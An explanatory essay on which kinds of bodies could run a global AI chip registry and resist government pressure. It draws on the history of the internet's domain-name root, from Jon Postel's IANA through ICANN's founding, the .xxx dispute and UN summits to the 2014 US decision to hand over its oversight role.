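# Who Should Control Chip Registries and Compute Oversight, and Whether Non-State Bodies Can Keep That Control

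## What a chokepoint is, who can hold one, and how governments apply pressure

A chip registry is a record of individual AI chips, their owners and their locations, updated from each chip's manufacture to its destruction. Proposals differ, but each needs somebody to keep the registry. Suppose a non-profit keeps it for the whole world, and a government orders the non-profit to hand over the registry or delete every entry for a rival country's companies. Could the non-profit refuse, and would it still be running the registry a year later?

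Whether a non-state body can keep control of a chip registry depends on where its office is, who pays for it, who picks its directors, and what chip owners would do if it gave in to government pressure. Other bodies run similar chokepoints in technical systems, including the internet's domain names and the messages that banks send one another. Governments have pressured those bodies for decades, and most of the evidence on whether a non-state body can keep this kind of control comes from them.

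A chokepoint is a point in a technical or supply system that users cannot easily avoid, so whoever controls it can watch them or shut them out. The holder is the body that runs the chokepoint from day to day. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, the sanctions scholar Fishman (2026) sets a stricter test for the chokepoints that countries use against each other. One country, or a group of close allies, must have a near monopoly, typically close to 90 percent of the market. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term, and cutting them off must hurt them far more than it hurts the country or group that does it. A chip registry would not pass that test merely by existing, because owners could ignore it unless a missing entry had consequences.

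### Three roles and four kinds of holder

A body other than the one that keeps the list may impose those consequences. The record role is keeping the list, which shows that a chip with a given serial number belongs to a particular company and sits in a particular data centre. The rule role is setting the rules that rely on the list, for instance that nobody may resell an unregistered chip. The gate role is granting or refusing access. A customs office might do this by stopping a crate, or a manufacturer by withholding software updates. One body may hold all three roles, or several may split them.

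This split affects how much harm the non-profit in the example can do by deleting a rival's entries. If it only keeps the record and no gatekeeper consults its list, the deletion embarrasses the registry, but the chips keep running. If manufacturers refuse service to any chip missing from the list, the deletion can cripple the rival. If the non-profit hands the list to a government, the government learns the same things regardless of who acts as gatekeeper.

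Four kinds of organisation can hold a chokepoint. A government agency answers to ministers and legislators. One example is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences for chips. A company answers to its owners and customers, and can have considerable gate power without any public mandate. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that firms in the chip supply chain can ration scarce capacity, set licensing terms or decline to serve particular customers and countries. A treaty organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), answers to its member states. In a multistakeholder body, companies, technical experts, civil society and governments share decisions, and governments have no final say. The best-known example is ICANN, the California non-profit that has coordinated domain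 names since 1998.

"Non-profit" refers to a legal form and "multistakeholder" to a way of making decisions, and a body can have one without the other. Because a non-profit is a legal entity, a particular country's law governs it, even if its board is international.

Sabbah and Uziel (2026), in *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, place ICANN and two standards bodies at the internet's "logical" layer of software and protocols, and chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC at the hardware layer of AI. A multistakeholder chip registry would therefore apply a form of organisation developed for protocols to trade in physical goods, which customs officers can seize. Treaty organisations have long experience with physical goods, but they take time to build. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, note that the IAEA's statute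 entered into force eleven years after the US first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946.

### AI chips, compute and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at the same time, as training and running AI models requires. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games; others are purpose-built accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A registry needs a way to distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests looking for large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and for circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that make up AI models. Its drafters expect these features to change as chip designs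 change.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. They measure the compute used in training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations, and a chip's speed in operations per second. People often confuse the two. Bernabei and colleagues, for example, give the European Union's threshold for AI models with "systemic risk", 10^25 FLOP, as a rate per second, although it is a total. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take a little over 300 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips running continuously would take under twelve days.

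Any total of compute across different chips is approximate. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, warn that compute is not a uniform commodity, because a chip that excels at one task may do badly at another. The research group Epoch AI uses each chip's peak speed to convert it into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. By that measure, the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the group published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* in January 2026.

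Compute attracts regulators because it is physical, unlike data and algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on industrial policy, repeats the well-known observation that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable, and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. These properties match the roles fairly closely. A record is possible because chips can be detected and counted, and a gate is possible because people can be denied access to them.

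The concentration has several causes at different stages of production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet light machines needed to print the finest patterns on silicon. Its newest machines cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML’s $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). TSMC, of Taiwan, manufactures around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and a small group of Korean and US firms supplies the high-bandwidth memory. Software further limits the choice of chip designs, because customers who switch from Nvidia's chips may have to rewrite programs and retrain engineers.

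*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a monitor would have to watch fewer than 20 factories. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer. By comparison, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use items controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states.

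Chip design is less concentrated than chip manufacturing. Fishman gives Nvidia more than 85 percent of the AI chip market, but that figure probably leaves out many of the chips that companies design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, most of it in its own TPUs. The total computing power of TPUs shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. A registry that relied on Nvidia's cooperation would therefore miss a large and growing share of AI chips. Starting at the factories would leave out far fewer, though it would still miss those made by China's own supply chain.

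An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular product to a particular buyer or destination. Where the law requires one, shipping without it is an offence. Licensing lets a government use an industrial bottleneck as a policy tool. If it has jurisdiction over a company with a monopoly, it can forbid a sale at any price, which goes further than the company's own power to charge more.

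### Watching and cutting off

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that global networks of money, information and goods tend to grow hubs, a few points with far more connections than the rest. Newcomers join where others already are because a service is more useful when more people use it. Hubs also gain information and experience that their smaller competitors lack. Businesses build hubs for convenience and profit, without needing an overall plan, and states later discover that they can use them.

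They can do so in two ways. The first is the panopticon effect, in which a state gathers information from whatever passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. The second is the chokepoint effect, in which a state cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. This term is narrower than "chokepoint", since a chokepoint allows watching as well as exclusion. In the opening example, the demand for the list is an attempt to use the panopticon effect, and the demand to delete a rival's entries is an attempt to use the chokepoint effect. The second demand succeeds only if some gatekeeper acts on the deletion.

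Farrell and Newman hold that a powerful state can produce either effect only if it has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and suitable institutions at home, meaning laws that compel the hub to act and an agency able to enforce them. In their account, the United States could make internet companies hand over data but lacked the legal means to make them cut other countries off. European privacy law limits what data companies may collect, which leaves European governments with less to seize. Where hubs lie in several countries, those countries' governments have to act together.

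A registry would therefore be safer in a country whose courts and statutes restrain its own government. But legislatures can change statutes, and Farrell and Newman observe that domestic institutions may shift when a country perceives a new threat from abroad.

Their theory does not fit a chip registry well in one respect. The hubs they studied grew because users found them convenient, but few chip owners would find it convenient to report their chips to a third party. To become a hub, a registry would probably need an agreement among manufacturers or a legal duty to report, and whoever imposed that duty could also withdraw it.

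### Why a capable holder is harder to control

States can seize the holder of a chokepoint, but the holder also has power of its own. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence in terms of any "actor" that exploits its network position for a bargaining advantage, and that wording does not exclude the body that runs the hub.

Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, trace such power to the assets that make intermediaries useful. They observe that most governance runs through intermediaries, which offer expertise, credibility, legitimacy or the capacity to get things done. Those assets also let an intermediary bargain, since the government would lose if the intermediary left or obstructed it. Abbott and colleagues think this power is a more basic problem than the one the usual theory emphasizes, which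 is that the agent knows more than the government employing it and can shirk unnoticed. Tighter control weakens the assets that make the intermediary useful, a problem they call the governor's dilemma.

A registry would pose this dilemma because a Chinese cloud company has little reason to report its chips truthfully to a body that it regards as an arm of the US government. If Washington wants an accurate list, it may have to leave the registry independent enough to refuse some of its orders. How much this protects the registry depends on how hard it is to replace. If the registry is a clerical office with a database and a few dozen staff, a government agency could probably learn its work quickly. Inspectors whom chip owners in many countries admit to their data centres would be harder to replace, because their successors would have to win that access again.

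### Five levers

Governments that want to move a holder have five main levers. Each depends on something the government must already have.

| Lever | What the government needs | What it could do to a chip registry |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement under which the holder works | Change the terms, veto decisions, or give the work to another body when the term ends |
| Law of the place where the body sits | The holder's office, staff or servers on its territory | Obtain a court order for the list, or forbid service to a sanctioned country |
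| Money | A large share of the holder's income | Withhold a grant or a membership fee |
| Appointment or removal of leaders | Votes on the board, or influence over those who vote | Install a compliant director, or leave posts empty until the body cannot act |
| Statutory takeover | Legislative authority over the holder or its function | Pass a law that moves the registry into an agency |

A contract can give a government leverage even if the government rarely uses it. ICANN's agreement with the US Commerce Department gave Washington what Farrell and Newman call an implicit veto, meant more as a safeguard against other governments than as a tool for everyday interference. Ending such a contract removes that leverage but not the government's other means of pressure.

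Local law is the hardest form of pressure for a non-state holder to escape. A corporation has to exist under some country's law, so moving to Geneva or Singapore only exchanges one government for another. A treaty organisation usually has immunity from its host's courts, but its members still fund its budget and vote on its leadership. Being abroad does help against governments other than the host's. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that states have trouble enforcing their laws on computing infrastructure abroad, and that other states may contest the attempt.

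A government may also bypass the holder and pressure the gatekeepers. If the non-profit refused to delete a rival's entries, a government with authority over the chipmakers could order them to ignore those entries. The rival would then lose access even though the record had not changed.

### Exit to a substitute

The holder's main defense against these levers is that its users may leave. Farrell and Newman write that states stay locked into a network only while the benefits of staying outweigh the disadvantages. A government that presses a registry too hard may end up controlling a list that nobody updates. The threat of users leaving works best before the government acts, while it still has something to lose.

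The threat is more credible when users would need longer to find a substitute. Fishman contrasts medical masks with rare earths. The United States imported about three quarters of its masks from China in January 2020, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year of the outbreak. A rare-earth mine typically takes nine years to begin production. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds three other factors, which are the cost of switching, the time it takes to qualify a new supplier, and the size of inventories. Nearly all of these factors put buyers of AI chips at a disadvantage. The chips are also hard to stockpile and have a useful life of only a few years.

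Even so, buyers switch suppliers when they have to. By April 2026, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, after tighter US controls led to a pause in Nvidia's official exports there. Epoch AI, which made the estimate, cautions that it is based on rated speeds and may not reflect real performance. Huawei's chips were also far from a full replacement for Nvidia's. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling.

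Leaving a registry is different from leaving a chip supplier because anyone with a copy of the database could set up a second registry in weeks, at trivial cost compared with a chip factory. The hard part would be getting manufacturers, customs offices and buyers to switch to the new list at roughly the same time. Farrell and Newman think this need for coordination is a large part of what protects an established hub.

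Coordinating a move to a new registry might be easier for AI compute than for banking or the internet, because there are so few owners. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute. But all five are subject to US law, so the US government could forbid them to leave the existing registry. The Chinese government could order Chinese owners to leave it, even if they wanted to stay. The decision may therefore depend more on governments than on the owners.

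## 1983 to 1998: how the domain-name root came to a private corporation

The domain name system translates names that people can remember, such as www.miami.edu, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Before it existed, computers on the US research network that grew into the internet relied on copies of a single list. The list became a burden to maintain, and in 1983 the engineer Paul Mockapetris specified a replacement that spread the records across many computers. The new system still depended on one small file at the top. Over the next fifteen years, responsibility for that file passed from a university researcher to a California non-profit.

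### How the root zone works

That file is the root zone. It lists every top-level domain, such as .edu or .ru, with the addresses of the servers that hold each domain's records. When someone types www.miami.edu into a browser, a program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider, looks up the address. If it has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server. The root server replies with the addresses of the .edu servers, an .edu server replies with the address of the University of Miami's server, and that server supplies the address of the website. The resolver keeps each answer for a while, so most lookups never reach the root.

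By the late 1990s there were thirteen root servers. The "A" server held the master copy of the root file, and the other twelve copied changes from it daily. Froomkin (2000) argues in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* that the master copy was authoritative only because the other operators chose to load it and because almost every resolver came with those thirteen servers' addresses installed. Anybody could publish a different root file, and several groups did, but few people could reach the domains in those files because doing so meant changing obscure settings.

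Whoever edited the master copy could still do a lot of damage. If they deleted a country's domain, names in it would stop working for most users as stored answers expired. Froomkin expected this to work at most once, because operators abroad would then stop copying the master, even if that split the internet's names into rival systems.

### Postel's list and Network Solutions' monopoly

Jon Postel began keeping the network's lists as a graduate student in Los Angeles. In 1972 he proposed "a czar (me?)" to hand out one type of number, and he did roughly that for the next quarter of a century. He later took the work to the University of Southern California. He and his colleagues worked under the name Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), and their tasks became known as the IANA functions. They maintained the contents of the root zone, allocated blocks of internet addresses and recorded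 protocol numbers. Postel decided which top-level domains would exist and chose the people who ran each country's domain.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for all this through research contracts. IANA had no legal existence of its own. In *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, described it as more a function than an entity. In 1994 Postel and his colleague Joyce Reynolds wrote that the Internet Society, a non-profit with roots among the network's engineers, had helped charter IANA. But IANA was older than the Internet Society, and Froomkin considers IANA to have been a government contractor throughout.

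On 31 December 1992 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funded the civilian part of the internet, signed an agreement with another contractor, a Virginia company called Network Solutions. From 1993 Network Solutions registered names in .com, .org and .net and operated the A server. The agreement required it to follow IANA's policies. Postel therefore set most of the rules, Network Solutions kept the record, and the root-server operators could bypass either of them by loading a different file.

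NSF had expected the registration work to cost it about $1 million a year. In September 1995 it let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each name, with 30 percent going to a fund for internet infrastructure. According to NTIA's *Improvement of Technical Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), that fund had collected more than $46 million by February 1998, which implies over $150 million in fees. Businesses that wanted to compete needed new top-level domains, and nobody was sure who could approve them.

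In March 1997 PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new domains to the root. Network Solutions replied that only IANA could authorise additions. IANA answered that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create domains without a consensus in the internet community. It may have said this partly because PGP Media had filed a lawsuit naming it as a co-conspirator. Network Solutions then asked NSF, its funding agency, which told it in June to add no new domains, and the company complied. Froomkin reads the exchange as proof that NSF controlled the root file in practice.

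### The gTLD-MoU: a route through Geneva

Postel and the Internet Society were meanwhile trying to settle the matter themselves. In May 1996 Postel proposed up to fifty new registries, each with up to three top-level domains. When engineers could not agree on that plan, IANA and the Internet Society set up a committee that included two United Nations agencies based in Geneva, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO). In 1997 the committee's plan became a memorandum of understanding (the gTLD-MoU) on generic top-level domains, those that belong to no country.

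The memorandum provided for seven new domains. A consortium of competing companies, the Council of Registrars (CORE), would sell names in all of them. A separate committee would oversee policy, and WIPO would help resolve trademark disputes. The signatories met in Geneva and deposited the memorandum with the ITU. The US government had taken part in the early discussions but did not sign.

People who were involved still disagree about how much the plan's backers meant to take over. In an exchange of letters about *Ruling the Root* in The Internet Protocol Journal, Milton Mueller, a historian of these disputes, wrote that the planning committee had treated the root as its own, and that Postel and the Internet Society saw the committee as a way to keep IANA funded once US money ended. Dave Crocker, an engineer whom Postel had appointed to the committee, disagreed and said it was subordinate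 to IANA.

CORE signed up almost a hundred registrars and built a working registry in San Francisco. John Gilmore, who took part, recalls that the registry was already handling test transactions (message reproduced in Carpenter 2025, *Jon Postel's papers*). But customers could use its domains only if the seven new entries appeared in the root zone. Network Solutions ran the server that held the master copy of that zone, and the new entries threatened its monopoly. Gilmore says Postel feared the company would refuse to load them.

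### January 1998: the root moves and moves back

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed root-server operators asking them to copy the root zone from a machine that IANA ran instead of from the A server. He told them the contents would be identical. He called the change a "small step" and wrote that IANA should at some point edit and publish the file itself. According to Froomkin, Postel approached only operators outside the control of Network Solutions and the US government, and most of them complied. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers moved, while the Internet Hall of Fame puts the number at eight.

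Gilmore believes the operators of a US Army server also received a request and told Network Solutions. The news soon reached Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser leading a review of domain-name policy, who telephoned Postel and told him to restore the old arrangement. In Gilmore's hostile retelling, Magaziner threatened to end Postel's career on the internet. Magaziner was later quoted as having warned of criminal charges, although Froomkin could not identify a statute that would have applied. On 3 February Postel wrote to the operators again, said a "test" was complete and asked them to return to the A server.

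Officials were milder in public, but not entirely consistent. Magaziner told reporters that IANA was within its rights to run such a test, but Becky Burr of the Commerce Department told the Associated Press that the government was very concerned (*History of unannounced changes to the DNS core*, 2003).

Postel's redirection of the root servers probably was not just a test. Simon (2002), in *Re: anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, published the emails and pointed out that Postel's original instruction mentioned neither a test nor a plan to switch back. Simon also had Magaziner on tape saying that Postel had suggested calling it a test to save face. Crocker defends Postel in *DNS root redirection test*, describing the change as a contingency plan in case Network Solutions declared independence. People in Postel's circle did fear this, but his statement to the press did not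 mention it. Mueller, who interviewed people involved in the effort, attributes the move to worry about the direction of US policy. Postel may well have had both reasons.

Moving the root took a few emails and a changed setting on each server, and ordinary users noticed nothing. Postel had no legal power over the operators, who acted because they trusted him. The government could reverse the move without relying on any law about domain names, because it paid for Postel's work, had a contract with the company that ran the A server, and could frighten a researcher whose university had lawyers on the call. In his exchange with Crocker, Mueller argued that whoever funds the work controls it.

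Nobody knows what would have happened if Postel had refused. The government could have cut off his funding, but it had no obvious way to give orders to the operators in Stockholm, London and Tokyo. Froomkin counted in 2000 that the US government or its contractors ran seven of the twelve servers that copied the A server. Those seven would presumably have stayed with the government, so a refusal might have left the internet with two roots. Most engineers dreaded that outcome, which gave Postel a reason to back down apart from Magaziner's threats.

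A chip registry would depend on customs offices and chipmakers. They would be less free than these operators to do what a respected engineer asked, because customs offices belong to governments and chipmakers need export licences.

The Commerce Department closed the gap later in 1998 by amending the government's agreement with Network Solutions so that the company needed written approval for every change to the root zone.

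### From the Green Paper to the White Paper

NTIA released its own plan, known as the Green Paper, on 30 January 1998, two days after Postel's email. Under this draft regulation, a new private non-profit would take over the IANA functions and oversee the root servers. The non-profit would have its headquarters in the United States and a board of fifteen, with no government officials. Network Solutions would hand over the A server when the government told it to. The government would add up to five new registries during the transition and give up its oversight by 30 September 2000.

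The government received more than 650 comments on the draft. Postel commended the government on it in IANA's formal response of 20 March, which Mayo (1998) circulated in *DNS: Jon Postel's response to the Green Paper*. In testimony to Congress, Burr described support for a private non-profit as close to a consensus. A few commenters wanted the United Nations or the ITU to take charge, and a few wanted the US government to stay in charge. The people who answered a US agency's request for comments were not a representative sample of the world's internet users, but they included a number of foreign governments and companies.

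NTIA then dropped the draft regulation and on 5 June published the White Paper, a statement of policy with no legal force. The government would no longer choose new domains or set the criteria for registrars. It left those decisions to the future corporation, which it invited the private sector to create.

NTIA chose a private body because it thought research agencies should not direct a commercial medium, and because a growing share of users lived outside the United States and wanted a say. It also expected a private process to be more flexible than government and able to keep up with the internet's growth. NTIA ruled out management by individual states or intergovernmental organisations, and Magaziner argued that both worked too slowly for the new medium.

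NTIA argued separately that the corporation had to be American because the staff and expertise were already in the United States, and moving them would put stability at risk. Critics objected that this would impose US law on the whole internet. NTIA replied that the corporation had to have its headquarters somewhere, and that people would raise similar objections to any other country. NTIA was right about that, but the United States was the only country that also had contracts with the people who ran the root.

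Other critics disputed the US government's right to hand over the root. In *DNS: US White Paper* (1998), a post to an Australian mailing list, Mayo wrote that IANA's authority "comes from below" and not from its modest DARPA funding. On this view, the government was giving away something that belonged to the operators and users who had accepted Postel's decisions. The events of January had already shown that their acceptance gave Postel only limited protection.

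The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig complained that the government was building an important new jurisdiction outside the reach of the Constitution. Froomkin raised a similar objection. If the Commerce Department controlled the corporation's decisions, he argued, it was making regulations without the public notice and court review that US law requires of agencies. If it did not control them, it had given public power to a private group, which the Constitution restricts. He also doubted that Congress had ever authorised the department to regulate domain names. Working through a private body let the department avoid that question, an advantage NTIA did not include in its list of reasons.

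### ICANN's founding

About 150 people met in a hotel in Reston, Virginia, in July 1998 to design the new corporation. Anyone could take part. In *The Problem of the Root*, the opening chapter of *Ruling the Root*, Mueller (2002) compares the mood to that of the first meetings of England's Long Parliament. Further meetings followed in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires. Meanwhile, Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, were privately drafting bylaws and recruiting directors, and their version won. Mueller writes that more powerful players had lost patience with how slow an open process was.

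Sims and Postel's corporation, ICANN, was formed in California on 30 September 1998. Governments could not hold seats on its board, but they had influenced who did. Froomkin reports that European Union officials and Sims recruited most of the first directors, and that Magaziner helped to recruit Esther Dyson, the technology publisher who became chair. The organisers had picked directors who took no part in the earlier disputes, and expected Postel to supply the technical authority as chief technical officer. He died on 16 October, aged 55, leaving ICANN with a board that few engineers knew and without the man whose requests the operators had followed in January.

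ICANN therefore depended heavily on its agreement with the Commerce Department, signed on 25 November. The agreement set up a joint project to "design, develop, and test" methods of private management, but it did not hand over the root (ICANN, 1998). The department would keep its oversight of the existing functions until the parties agreed otherwise, and either side could leave on 120 days' notice. The agreement was due to expire on 30 September 2000, the date by which NTIA had said the government's role should end, but the last US contract ran until 2016.

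Neither party paid the other under the agreement. ICANN expected to spend between $750,000 and $1 million in its first six months and had to raise the money elsewhere. It later collected fees from companies that wanted to sell names in .com, .org and .net, and from Network Solutions. Network Solutions accepted ICANN's authority only after pressure from the Commerce Department, and in return for keeping the .com registry. ICANN could charge these fees because it influenced access to the root, and the department could take away that influence by ending the agreement.

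## 1998 to 2016: governments contest ICANN and the United States gives up its contract

The joint project that tied ICANN to the Commerce Department was supposed to last two years but lasted until 2009, and the department kept direct control of the root zone until 2016. In the meantime, other governments tried at two sets of UN conferences to get a formal say over the internet's names but got very little, and the United States gave up its role only when it could choose the successor.

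### What Washington held

The department's main instrument was a contract to perform the IANA functions. ICANN first signed one in February 2000, and NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract* lists four more, from 2001, 2003, 2006 and 2012. NTIA's November 2011 tender set the price at zero and let the contractor charge others only fees that a federal official had approved. The contractor had to be an American-owned firm or university that kept its main operations and systems in the United States.

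Since 1998 the department had also approved every change to the root zone. If the operator of .fr wanted to list a new server, it sent a request to ICANN, which checked the request and passed it to NTIA. NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed its own procedures and told Verisign to make the change. Verisign edited the master file because it had bought Network Solutions in 2000 and inherited that company's agreement with the department.

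In slides from 2014, NTIA called its part in managing the root zone "clerical and administrative". Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, disagreed in a comment under CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* (2014). He pointed out that NTIA could ignore what ICANN sent or give Verisign its own instructions. The two descriptions are compatible, because NTIA's daily work was clerical but nothing could enter the root without its approval.

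### The .xxx dispute

ICM Registry, a company run by the British entrepreneur Stuart Lawley, wanted to sell names ending in .xxx to pornographers. ICANN passed over an application in 2000. In 2004 ICM applied again, this time for a "sponsored" domain, which is reserved for a defined community that makes its own rules. An outside panel doubted that pornographers were such a community, but on 1 June 2005 ICANN's board voted six to three to negotiate a contract. Two months earlier the chair of the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), through which governments advise the board, had written that no member had raised specific reservations.

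Commerce Department staff were relaxed about .xxx at first. ICM later obtained their emails under the Freedom of Information Act, and the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics critical of US oversight, reviewed them in *Review of Documents Released under the Freedom of Information Act* (2006). In June 2005 an NTIA adviser asked colleagues for talking points on why .xxx was "a good thing and why we support it". When conservative groups such as the Family Research Council began to complain, officials told them that NTIA had only technical authority and gave them the phone numbers of ICANN executives. Officials also persuaded CNN and the Associated Press to cut references to the department's role.

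That policy changed on August 11, five days before ICANN's board was due to vote on the contract, when NTIA's head, Michael Gallagher, wrote to ask for more time. He cited nearly 6,000 letters and emails against the domain, many of them identical. The GAC's chair sent a similar request the next day, and much of the press credited him with the delay. The released emails show that Gallagher's letter came first and that his staff had sent copies to a dozen governments. They do not show who ordered the change of policy, because the department blacked out much of the record.

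Gallagher made no threat, but he may not have needed to, since the arbitrators who later reviewed the case found signs that officials had considered keeping .xxx out of the root even if ICANN approved it. ICANN's board sent the contract back for changes, voted it down nine to five in May 2006, and rejected the application in March 2007, nine to five again with one abstention. Susan Crawford, one of the dissenters, said ICANN existed precisely to prevent "chokepoint control" of domain names by governments.

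ICM then used ICANN's independent review process. In February 2010 the three arbitrators held, by two to one, that the board had accepted ICM's community in June 2005 and had broken its own policy by reopening the question. ICANN (2016) later filed their declaration as an exhibit in another dispute. The arbitrators called the governments' views "undoubtedly very influential" but could not say that those views were decisive, partly because a board that had simply given in would have refused much sooner. That inference is weak, because ICANN was also trying to look independent of Washington and so had good reason to take its time. But the board may also have had other reasons to refuse, since some directors had honest doubts about ICM's plan and support for .xxx within the pornography industry had been shrinking.

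All three arbitrators agreed that their ruling was only advisory. ICANN had to pay the costs of the case but did not have to change its decision. Its board approved .xxx anyway on 18 March 2011, by nine votes to three with four abstentions according to eWeek's *ICANN Approves .XXX Domain for Adult Web Content* (2011), although CircleID's *ICANN Approves .XXX* (2011) reported eight votes in favour. ICANN's *Approval of ICM Registry Application for .XXX* (2011) records that the board and the GAC had not reached a solution acceptable to both.

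The domain still needed NTIA's signature. On 6 April, Neelie Kroes, the European commissioner responsible for internet policy, wrote to the US commerce secretary asking for help delaying it while governments conferred. Lawrence Strickling, by then head of NTIA, replied that he shared her disappointment, but that reversing the decision unilaterally would not serve the long-term interest of the United States or the internet. Both letters appear in TheDomains' *Here is The Letter The EU Sent To The US* (2011). The domain went into the root in April.

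In April 2011 the U.S. government had more legal power over .xxx than ICANN did, but chose not to use it. An open veto would have confirmed what other governments said about American control of the internet. Its 2005 request for a delay had carried much less risk and had kept the domain off the internet for almost six years.

### The cancelled tender

Strickling had a less conspicuous way to apply pressure, because the IANA contract was about to expire. In December 2010 he met ICANN's board in Cartagena, Colombia. *How the US shaped the new ICANN*, published by the trade news site Domain Incite, which obtained the transcript, reports that he told the directors he had no view on which domains they should approve, but would judge how well they made decisions. He also wanted them to take the GAC more seriously. Later that week the board postponed its decision on .xxx, and afterwards it began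 consulting governments before important votes.

In June 2011 NTIA published a draft of the next contract. For each new domain, ICANN would have to document "consensus support from relevant stakeholders" and show that the domain was in the global public interest. Domain Incite described this as a back-door veto for governments, since NTIA could refuse any domain that the GAC had opposed. Under the milder tender that followed in November, ICANN would have to show that it had followed its own policies, and that its process had let stakeholders comment and had served the public interest.

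ICANN bid, but NTIA cancelled the tender in March 2012 because no proposal met the requirements. The requirements included a company-wide conflict-of-interest policy and a clear separation between the staff who processed root-zone changes and the people who made policy. NTIA did not say publicly where ICANN had fallen short. It extended the old contract by six months, reissued the tender in April and chose ICANN in July. The new contract ran to September 2015, with two options to extend it by two years each, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *US Awards Contract For Key Internet Function To ICANN* (2012).

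NTIA probably never meant to replace ICANN, and there was no obvious substitute. But the cancellation put ICANN's authority in doubt at an awkward time, while it was taking applications for hundreds of new domains. A chip registry under a fixed-term contract would face the same risk at each renewal.

### The summits and the Dubai treaty

Gallagher's .xxx letter reached ICANN three months before the United Nations' World Summit on the Information Society met in Tunis in November 2005. American control of the root was the summit's most disputed subject. China, Brazil and others wanted an intergovernmental body to oversee names and addresses. Governments had failed to agree at the summit's first meeting, in Geneva in December 2003, so they asked the UN secretary-general to appoint a working group. In July 2005 the group proposed four models, three of which included a new international council.

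On 30 June, before the group had reported, the Commerce Department announced that the United States would keep its historic role in authorising changes to the root. In September the European Union, which had mostly sided with Washington, proposed that governments jointly set the principles for managing names and addresses. That left the United States isolated, and the .xxx affair also hurt its position.

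The United States still kept control of the root. The compromise, known as the Tunis Agenda, declared that all governments should have an equal role in internet governance and that no country should interfere with another's top-level domain, but it left ICANN and its contract alone. Critics got the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to decide anything, and a promise of "enhanced cooperation" that nobody defined. The UN reviewed the agreement in 2015 and 2025.

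The next attempt went through the ITU, the UN agency from which Postel's circle had sought support in 1997. In December 2012 its members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed that governments should have equal rights to manage the internet, including its names and numbers. They withdrew the proposal after the United States and its allies objected, but the final text still contained articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to take part in internet governance. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did so at the conference, and the 55 that did not included the United States, Japan and most of Europe.

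Although a majority of the governments present had signed, nothing about the root changed. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States had refused. It held the contract, and both the company that edited the root zone and the agency that approved each edit were there. Discontented governments could still have set up a rival root, but that would have risked dividing the internet.

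### From Snowden to the March 2014 announcement

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began disclosing the agency's surveillance of internet traffic. The United States had always argued that it should keep the IANA contract because it was a careful steward with no wish to exploit its position. After Snowden's disclosures few governments would accept that, even though none of the programmes he revealed depended on control of the root zone, which holds no private messages.

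The technical organisations then opposed the arrangement too. On 7 October 2013 the heads of ten of them, including ICANN, the main internet standards bodies and the five regional registries for internet addresses, met in Montevideo and issued a joint statement. They warned that pervasive monitoring was undermining users' trust, and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions, with all governments taking part on an equal footing. By signing, ICANN was publicly asking for an end to the contract it worked under. Its chief executive then met Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, whose communications the United States had monitored, and she agreed to host a conference on internet governance in April 2014.

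On 14 March, before the conference met, NTIA announced that it would hand over its role and asked ICANN to organise the drafting of a plan. The plan had to have broad support, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of users of the IANA services, and preserve an open internet and the multistakeholder model. NTIA also said it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement.

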